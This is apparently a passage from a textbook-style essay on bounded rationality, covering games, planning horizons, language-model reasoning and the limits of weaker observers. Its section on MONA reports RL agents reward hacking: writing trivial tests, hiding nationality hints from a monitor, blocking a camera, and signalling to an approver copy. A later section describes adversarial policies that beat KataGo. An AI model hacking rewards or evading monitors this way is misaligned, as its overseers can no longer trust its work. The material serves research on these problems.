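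The trick stops working once the automata are exponentially large. With about 2ᴺ states, a player can have a separate state for every history, and Neyman's survey confirms that the original equilibria then return. For 100 rounds that is about 10³⁰ states, so players with enormous but smaller memories can still cooperate. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, only one player's memory needs to be limited in this way, provided that neither automaton is too small. Russell and Subramanian counted Neyman's theorem as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

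The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it, because constant defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many outcomes between the two. The business-card strategies also describe people poorly, since people do not start a game with random passwords. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that cooperation achieved by exhausting a machine's memory will collapse if there is noise. One misread move in a card would be enough to start the punishment.

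### Charging for memory

A player with a fixed limit on states has no penalty for using all of them. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) instead lets players use as many states as they like but gives them a slight preference for fewer. Players care first about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, and prefer the smaller machine only when two machines give the same payoff.

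Even a fee this small can destroy cooperation. Suppose both players use a "grim" machine, which cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Neither reaches the punishing state, so each can remove that state and save the fee. But a player without it can no longer punish defection, so the other does better by defecting. Rubinstein compares this to organisations and abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

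A threat can survive if the states used to carry it out have another use. In one of Rubinstein's solutions, the players take turns exploiting each other, so each alternates between 4 and 0 and averages 2. If a player refuses to cooperate when its turn comes, the other stays in its defecting state until the first player cooperates. That state is also needed in normal play, so neither player gains by dropping it. Rubinstein proved that the players must either defect forever or follow some cycle of this kind. They never reach the 3 each that full cooperation would give.

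The result depends on letting players discard states during the game. Consider a machine that starts by defecting, cooperates once the other player has also defected, and returns to defection if the other defects again. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Both states are used, and neither player can do better by choosing a different machine at the start. But after the first round, each could drop the defecting state, so Rubinstein rules this pair out. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein later required only that players choose well at the start. They still found fewer equilibrium payoffs than in the standard theory, which allows every feasible average payoff that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) showed that all of these payoffs are possible again if using more memory actually lowers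 a player's payoff and players can choose their machines at random.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass generalised the idea to machine games in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008). Each player chooses a program, and the player's utility can depend on the running time, memory or other complexity of the programs as well as on the moves. They considered the automata in the earlier cooperative equilibria too large and complex to explain why people cooperate, and offered a simpler explanation. Suppose players value each round at 0.95 times the one before. In a game of 100 rounds, the extra point from defecting at the end is worth only about 0.006 at the start. If keeping count lowers a player's utility by more than that, the player should use tit-for-tat without counting rounds. This assumes that tit-for-tat's own memory carries no penalty, since otherwise players would discard that memory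 for the reason Rubinstein gave.

When computation reduces players' payoffs, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the deduction is slightly larger for choosing at random than for always making the same move. Whatever the other player does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the deduction, and therefore better after it. So neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to a move that beats the other's. Nash's theorem does not apply because it assumes that randomising carries no deduction.

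### Does the player with more memory win?

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player whose moves are predictable will lose. An automaton with n states can protect itself by repeating a randomly chosen cycle of n moves. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that an opponent gains almost no advantage in the long run unless its number of states grows exponentially with n. A 20-state player has about a million possible cycles, and an opponent needs roughly that many states or more to identify and exploit the cycle. With enough states, the opponent can win almost every round.

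Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, study games between two players with nearly equal power. In their model, a player commits to a repeating sequence of moves, and its power is the length of the sequence. At first, each player has to use its full length. Suppose one player repeats HT and the other repeats HTT. Over six rounds, every move in the first sequence meets every move in the second exactly once, so each player in effect faces a random mixture. The first player wins half the rounds and could win two thirds by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6. As the sequences get longer, the players can choose them so that this gain shrinks towards zero.

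If the sequences are equally long, each move always meets the same opposing move. A player who wins half the rounds or fewer could rewrite its sequence to win all of them. Someone can therefore always gain at least half a point per round, so no equilibrium is possible, however long the sequences are. If players may also use sequences shorter than their maximum, there is no equilibrium between players of unequal power either, because the stronger one can match the weaker one's length. Li and Deng prove that in matching pennies at least one player can then always gain 1/3 or more.

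Li and Deng call this failure to settle "trade" and present it as the reverse of the classic no-trade theorem, which says that rational agents with the same prior beliefs should not trade on private information. They infer that identical AI agents would trade and slightly different ones would not. The mathematics does not support so broad a conclusion, because the model has no goods or prices and its players cannot respond to what they see. Li and Deng justify the lack of responses by noting that a language model's weights are fixed when it is in use, but its output still depends on the moves it has been shown. The instability also depends on players committing to one definite sequence. If they could pick a sequence at random, Nash's theorem would again guarantee an equilibrium.

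### Guessing two thirds of the average

Memory hardly matters in a game that people play once, but they may still be limited by how far they follow the chain of "I think that you think". In a popular test of this, everyone in a group chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else works this out, the best guess is 22, and one more step gives 15. Players who continued this reasoning without limit, and expected everyone else to do the same, would reach the equilibrium, where everyone chooses 0. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

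Rosemarie Nagel ran this experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). First-round guesses averaged about 37, and many were near 33 or 22. Guesses fell when the same groups played again. The first-round target was two thirds of 37, or about 25, so a level-2 player did well, but someone who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost.

A level-2 player in this model believes that everybody else is at level 1, which is odd for someone who has just noticed that people reason to different depths. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong changed this in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). Their players reply to a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right proportions. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

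f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. They found that an average of about 1.5 fits many games. With τ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses:

| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |

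In the cognitive hierarchy model, even the deepest thinkers guess no lower than about 22, because they allow for the many people who think fewer steps ahead. The predicted average guess is 33.5. An average level of thinking, τ, of about 1.1 would give the average of 37 that Nagel found, so the best value of τ varies between experiments.

Someone estimated to be at a low level may be able to think further, but may have stopped because they expected others to stop. Both models need an assumption about how level-0 players choose. Random choice is plausible when players pick a number between 0 and 100, but less so in a game where one option stands out.

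### Players who make mistakes and expect them

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey limited players' precision in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but not always, and everyone's beliefs about the others' mistakes are correct. The usual version uses softmax choice. If Uᵢ(a) is player i's expected payoff from action a, given how the others actually play, then

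pᵢ(a) = e^(λUᵢ(a)) / Σ e^(λUᵢ(b))

Each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so we have to solve for them together. When λ = 0, everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported a good test case, an uneven version of matching pennies. The row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. Row gets $3.20 for top-left, $0.80 for bottom-right and $0.40 otherwise. Column gets $0.80 whenever row gets $0.40, and $0.40 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, row must choose top half the time, because only this makes column indifferent between left and right. The size of the $3.20 prize affects only column's strategy, which is to choose left one time in eight. This prediction is strange because most people in row's place would be drawn to the large prize.

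The table below shows the solutions to the two softmax equations, with λ measured per dollar. The last rows show the cognitive hierarchy prediction for τ = 1.5 and what people did.

| Model | Row chooses top | Column chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 74% | 45% |
| Quantal response, λ = 3 | 85% | 30% |
| Quantal response, λ = 10 | 71% | 15% |
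| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that row favours the large prize. In this equilibrium, column makes mistakes and so chooses left more often than in the Nash equilibrium, which makes top the better choice for row. But no value of λ makes row choose top more than about 85% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts row's choices more accurately. In that model, row players at every level above 0 choose top because they expect many column players to choose without thinking about row's incentives.

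McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from several earlier experiments and found that it usually described them better than Nash equilibrium did. A better fit is easy to get, because the model has an extra parameter and includes random choice and Nash-like play as extremes. We can easily improve the fit further in the uneven game. If we give row a λ of 28 and column a λ of 4.5, the model matches both observed percentages exactly, but this isn't evidence for the model because we have fitted two adjustable numbers to two observations.

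Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved a general version of this objection in 2008. Quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game if researchers can freely choose the distribution of the players' errors. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the form of the errors, as the softmax version does, and using a λ estimated in one game to predict play in another.

The models of depth and precision explain players' mistakes differently. A level-2 player replies perfectly to a wrong belief about the others, while a player in a quantal response equilibrium has the right belief but replies imperfectly. We could distinguish the two models by asking people, before they choose, what they expect the others to do. Neither model would explain cooperation by automata, which reply perfectly to correct beliefs but can use only strategies that fit in their memory.

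### How deeply do language models reason?

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Iuliia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues repeated classic guessing experiments with several language models. All the models except Llama chose lower numbers than people had and adjusted their guesses to how sophisticated their opponents were supposed to be.

The models did worse with only one opponent, although that game is easier. With two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose and a player doesn't need to predict the other's guess. The models still struggled to find this strategy, which suggests that their low guesses in larger groups did not come entirely from working out the logic of the game.

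Jingru Jia, Zehua Yuan and colleagues tested 22 models on a wider range of games in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025). They estimated depth of reasoning with a method that accounts for both limited depth and noisy choice, so that an occasional odd move would not be mistaken for shallow thinking. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all trained to reason at length before answering, did best in most of the games. Larger models did not always reason more deeply, and prompting a model to think step by step helped only some of them. Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the ranking is out of date.

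A single guess is an even weaker measure of reasoning depth for a language model than for a person. The two-thirds game appears in many textbooks, so a model could answer 0 from memory, or 22 because its training data included Nagel's results. An experimenter could make recall less useful by changing the fraction to 0.37, where the first two steps give 18.5 and 6.8. The experimenter could also state how the opponents choose, for example that all of them give the best reply to random guesses. A model that then fails to answer 6.8 has made a reasoning mistake, because the opponents' depth of reasoning is given.

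## How far ahead should a limited agent plan?

An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. One more step of reasoning adds a single calculation in a guessing game, but in chess it multiplies the computation. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so each extra ply (one move by one player) means about 35 times as many lines of play. Looking four plies ahead means examining about 1.5 million lines, and looking six ahead means about 1.8 billion. A computer that examines a million lines a second would need half an hour for six plies and 26 days for eight.

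### Planning with a limited view

Chess programs usually search to some depth and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, a quick estimate of who is winning. They then work backwards by minimaxing, which assumes the program will pick the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest.

A program can skip lines of play that can't affect the result. Suppose one move guarantees a score of 3, and the opponent has a reply to a second move that leads to a score of 1. The program can reject the second move without examining any other replies to it. This method, alpha–beta pruning, never changes the program's choice. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it scores about 3 million positions when searching eight plies ahead, only twice as many as a full search scores at four. Monte Carlo tree search instead saves work by sampling possible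 futures.

A robot often has to move before it has a complete plan. In *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Ruml describes real-time search, in which the agent searches for a fixed time, takes the first step of its best partial plan and then searches again from its new position.

The partial plan with the lowest known cost isn't always the best one to start. In an example that Ruml takes from Pemberton and Korf, a traveller can reach one town at a cost of 0.49 or another at 0.51. Two roads lead on from each town, costing 0.30 and 0.50 from the first and 0.35 each from the second. Each road then splits into two final stretches with unknown costs between 0 and 1, which the traveller learns on reaching the town. The lowest known cost is 0.79 through the first town and 0.86 through the second. But the expected total is slightly lower through the second town, at 1.060 compared with 1.066, because its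 two roads cost the same and the traveller can take whichever of the four final stretches costs least.

A fixed depth limit also causes the horizon effect, which the chess programmer Hans Berliner described in 1973. Suppose a program searches four plies and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop, worth three pawns, on the fourth. It can delay that loss to the sixth ply by giving up a pawn with check. The four-ply search then shows a loss of one pawn instead of three, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop too. Programmers reduce the problem by searching further whenever a capture or other forcing move is pending, but a slow threat can still lie beyond the limit.

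### When a deeper search chooses worse

Searching deeper can do harm, although researchers long assumed it could not. Nau (1982) showed this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each containing a 1 with probability 0.38 and a 0 otherwise. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1. The natural evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board.

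Nau compared this with an "incremental" game, which has the same moves but fills the board differently. Each move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square contains a 1 if the values on the path to it sum to more than zero. The table shows how often a player with 14 moves left finds the winning move when only one of two moves wins.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
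|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |

In Pearl's game, a player who searches 12 moves ahead does no better than someone tossing a coin. A player who searches 13 moves ahead always chooses correctly, because the search reaches positions whose winner it can determine. Evaluating positions by counting the 1s becomes much more reliable as the board shrinks, so inaccurate evaluation near the end of the game does not explain the poor play at 12 moves.

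Whether deeper search helps depends on how similar neighbouring positions are. Minimaxing treats estimates as exact and repeatedly takes the highest or lowest, so it tends to select estimates that are wrong. In the incremental game, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, so several estimates support the same conclusion. In Pearl's game, by contrast, the two halves of a board are independent. Nau suggested that chess resembles the incremental game, which would explain why deeper search has helped chess programs so much.

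Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, traced the pathology to three factors: the number of moves per position, the similarity of nearby positions, and the number of different values the evaluation function can give. They also found situations in real games, including chess endgames, where looking further ahead led to worse choices. It sometimes helps to replace minimaxing with a procedure that combines evaluations as if they were probabilities of winning, which Nau tested in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*.

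Lookahead pathology also occurs outside games with an opponent. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes it as a practical problem for agents that have to find a route while moving. In *Thinking Too Much* (2008), Luštrek and Bulitko studied it in agents that search the area around them and estimate the remaining distance from its edge to the goal.

### Short plans for uncertain models

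A long plan can also fail because the agent has a poor model of the world. In an MDP, the discount factor γ sets a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps and 0.99 to about 100. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate the discount factor used to measure success, γₑ, from the one the agent plans with, γ, and ask when γ should be smaller than γₑ.

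A shorter planning horizon may work better for a reason similar to why take-the-best can beat regression. With a discount factor of γ = 0, an agent that knows the rewards picks the highest immediate one, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. As γ rises, so does the number of policies that could be optimal under some model of the world. With 10 states and 2 actions, that number can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent that chooses among so many policies using little data may overfit.

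Suppose the agent has observed n results of every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, it loses no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

compared with the best policy. Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ but shrinks with more data.

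The formula correctly shows which way to adjust the horizon, but it is too loose for choosing a specific one. With 10 states, 2 actions, γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, its upper bound on the loss is more than 120R, although no policy can lose more than 100R. Jiang and colleagues instead recommend trying several values of γ on part of the data and testing the resulting plans on the rest.

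In experiments on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, an agent learned each MDP from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. Its success was measured with a discount factor of γₑ = 0.99, but the discount factor that worked best for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of fewer than three steps. This value rose as the agent got more data. These MDPs favour short plans because random transitions quickly wipe out the effects of any one action. Looking only three steps ahead is riskier for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes.

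The same pattern appeared when the agent knew the rules exactly but could only sample possible futures. In a simulated rock-collecting task, an intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. If the agent has an exact model and can solve it fully, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is that it saves computation. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a shorter horizon in that case.

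### How far do people and machines look?

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated people's planning depth from their moves in a game similar to noughts and crosses. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. In the researchers' model, a player scores positions by their visible patterns, explores the most promising lines first, drops lines that look bad and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Unlike alpha–beta, this kind of pruning can miss a winning sequence. The model predicted 41% of people's moves exactly, and the positions it searched resembled where people looked.

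Thirty people then practised for five sessions. Their estimated planning depth grew by about one move, and their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those Elo points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

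The estimated change in planning depth is more trustworthy than the estimated depth itself. By the model's estimates, most people plan four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, which is more than players report. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimates. Planning further also does not guarantee better play. When people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned further but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. The two may be connected, since a player who recognises patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time.

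Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan studied how much lookahead a task requires in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Their paper *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's effective horizon as roughly the number of steps ahead an agent must search to find the best next action, if it evaluates the end of each sequence of actions by acting at random from there.

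A long game can need little lookahead. For example, ten decisions with 18 possible actions each allow about 3.6 trillion sequences. But if an agent can identify the best action at each decision by trying each one 100 times and then playing at random to the end, it can choose all ten actions with at most 180,000 steps of play. The effective horizon, a measure of how much lookahead a task needs, predicted the performance of standard RL methods better than earlier measures did on 155 tasks without randomness.

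Language models can look ahead too. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting a second line, the model represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line with a different ending. It had planned about a line ahead, even though its basic training consisted of predicting the next token.

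The length of task a model can complete is different from how far ahead it plans. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99, and cannot correct mistakes, has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If the probability rises to 0.999, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, even though it plans no further ahead. A model that can test its work and fix errors may work for hours while planning only its next few actions.

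Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a river crossing can require bringing back someone who has already crossed. The training data probably also contained fewer river crossings of that size, so the result does not show how planning depth alone affects performance. Developers have since released much stronger models.

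### What a short horizon does to behaviour

Suppose a fisher can earn 2 a day from a pond forever, or net every fish at once for 5 and earn nothing afterwards. A fisher who considers only today nets everything, because 5 is more than 2, and overlooks the income lost on later days.

A fisher who looks three days ahead plans to fish normally today and tomorrow and empty the pond on the third day, for a total of 9. The next morning, the fisher repeats the calculation and postpones emptying the pond by another day. This happens every day, so the pond is never emptied. Anyone relying on the original plan would wrongly expect the fisher to empty it on the third day.

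A discount factor shortens the horizon without these reversals. Fishing forever is worth 2/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5 when γ is above 0.6. The comparison is the same every day, so the fisher either empties the pond immediately or never plans to.

### Short-sighted training as a safety measure

Some researchers want to limit an AI system's horizon deliberately. An RL agent may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that the agent collects later. Ordinary RL reinforces the early action because it leads to the later reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

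immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing in training from setting up a later hack.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code earned high rewards and did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less during training but wrote better code.
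- A model summarised a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
- An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one and stopped.

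The researchers also varied the horizon in the grid. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without tampering.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to pass hints to the copy, and the hacking returned.

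These are small demonstrations. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers had told the model to write bad code at first, so that training had something to improve. The loan result is also weaker evidence about evading a monitor than it seems, because the model trained with ordinary RL probably avoided mentioning nationality from the start. It still hid its hints when the researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

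MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as code that just returns the answers its tests check for. The agent also still has a reason to mislead whoever approves its current action. And as the planned rhymes suggest, a model could still pursue a long-term goal it acquired in some other way, even after the incentive is removed from training.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent loses good plans that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a program trained with MONA might never have learned to play it. In Go this loss would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling plan is brilliant or harmful. Farquhar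 and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

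## What can a weaker observer know about a stronger agent's choices?

An agent that plans further ahead than a person will sometimes choose actions that the person cannot predict or explain. The person may still know something about how those actions will turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defined two terms for this in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

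### Two kinds of efficiency

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in some domain if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it uses.

Even a superintelligence could not count the hydrogen atoms in a star exactly. But you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow any reasoning that led you to expect this and correct its estimate. If the agent's estimate is x̂ and the true value is x, epistemic efficiency means that

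E[x − x̂ | everything you know, including x̂] = 0

An accurate forecaster can still make errors that you can predict. Suppose one forecaster is always 2 units too high, while another is off by 30 units, too high and too low equally often and in no pattern that you can see. The first is far more accurate, but you can improve its forecasts by subtracting 2. You can improve the second's only if you have evidence that it lacks. Someone holding a card that an agent has not seen can predict some of the agent's errors about that card, however intelligent the agent is. No one can remove every error, because, as the research group AI Impacts points out, a small uncertainty about the starting point of a chaotic process makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence.

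Both kinds of efficiency depend on who is observing. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example that most people cannot find a better move than the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's, but the chess program Stockfish can. The gap in skill also has to be large, because a slightly stronger opponent will usually beat you but will still make some blunders that you correctly recognise.

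### Prices that are wrong in an unknown direction

The main analogy for epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. Suppose a hedge fund discovers that other traders have overlooked a games company's popular product. The fund buys shares until the price reflects the discovery, which removes the error that made the purchases profitable. The price may still be badly wrong, and may fall sharply next month, but few people can reliably predict which way it will move.

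Markets are not efficient relative to everyone. The supplement mentions friends of its authors who made money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect shares. The analogy covers only estimates, because a share price does not choose a strategy. Share prices often jump when a company dismisses a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a mistake. Those investors could not profit by correcting the mistake, so it lasted for years. Yudkowsky concludes that companies are not instrumentally efficient, even if the market for their shares is epistemically efficient.

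### An unknown move and a known result

A weaker observer can be confident that a stronger agent will win without being able to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making them yourself. The argument applies an observation from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The editor John Campbell wrote "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" when he rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about a human with amplified intelligence.

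*Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, compares this to a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you'll arrive at the airport, because you know your friend wants to go there and trust them to find the way. A reader objected that this is nothing unusual, since a thermostat set to 20 °C lets you predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. The objection is right that the system doesn't have to be intelligent, but the observer does have to know its goal and have reason to think it can reach it.

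Knowing the goal also changes what a surprising move means. Suppose Deep Blue has an ordinary move that would give it a 60% chance of winning. It also has a strange move, which you think has a 10% chance of being brilliant and a 90% chance of being a blunder. A brilliant move would give it a 90% chance of winning, and a blunder would give it 20%. If Deep Blue always finds the better move and plays the strange one, you can conclude that the move is brilliant and that Deep Blue's chance of winning is 90%. If a program that picks moves at random plays it, you learn nothing about the move's quality, and the program's chance of winning is 27%.

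Even a low error rate weakens this conclusion substantially. If Deep Blue picks the worse of the two moves 5% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that the strange move is a blunder, and Deep Blue's chance of winning falls to about 68%. The relevant error rate is the one for positions like this, which may be very different from its overall rate.

### If you can see a better plan

Yudkowsky uses efficiency to criticise predictions about advanced AI. Suppose someone claims that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will follow a plan that yields a million, and you can think of one that yields two million. You should doubt that the AI will use the first plan, though you can't conclude that it will use yours, since it may have a better one. If it does use the first, either your plan has a flaw you missed or the AI's plan is better than it looks. Many film villains fail this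 test because much of the audience can think of a more effective plan. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, for example, an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it.

The inference assumes both that the agent is efficient and that you know its goal. If you have checked your plan carefully and the agent still chooses a worse one, at least one of these assumptions is probably false. A chess program that gives away its queen may be a poor player, or it may be playing the variant in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. One move isn't enough to tell which, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can produce the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out.

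A commenter on the Arbital article objected that few arguments about superintelligence need to assume efficiency, because a system that is smarter than people in only some ways could already be dangerous. The person who replied agreed that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defended the concept as a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will overlook something obvious. That answer is reliable only if very capable systems don't overlook obvious things.

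### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's neural network when choosing moves. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

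The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, so they added a rule to prevent that and trained another. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

The strength of the Go program KataGo depends partly on how many steps of tree search, or visits, it uses for each move. An adversarial program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

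One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's method from records of its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo was therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to him, although it was far better at ordinary Go.

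Another commenter on the Arbital article had tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The commenter assumed that it would correct any bias it knew about and would predict its own errors better than people could, and concluded that people could never find an error it had left uncorrected. But a highly skilled agent does not necessarily predict its own errors better than people do. KataGo was much stronger than the expert but much worse at recognising when it was about to lose a ring of stones.

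The weakness may have survived because KataGo learned by playing against itself, and neither side exploited a weakness that both shared. In a market, by contrast, a trader who exploits a wrong price helps to correct it. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The expert needed an algorithm to find the strategy but could then play it unaided.

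### Can training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

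| Defence | Visits per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, with a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the others used variations on the ring that a human player can easily defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the programs is as robust as a person, meaning that an opponent can still lead each of them into losing blunders that a person would not make.

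The defences had some effect. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well, and some of the new attacks failed when KataGo searched for longer. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The attackers could also practise as often as they liked against a copy that never learned from its losses, which a person facing a stronger agent might not be able to do. But the expert also beat programs he had no special access to, so one person's practice on a copy can help someone else against the original.

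### Uneven abilities in language models

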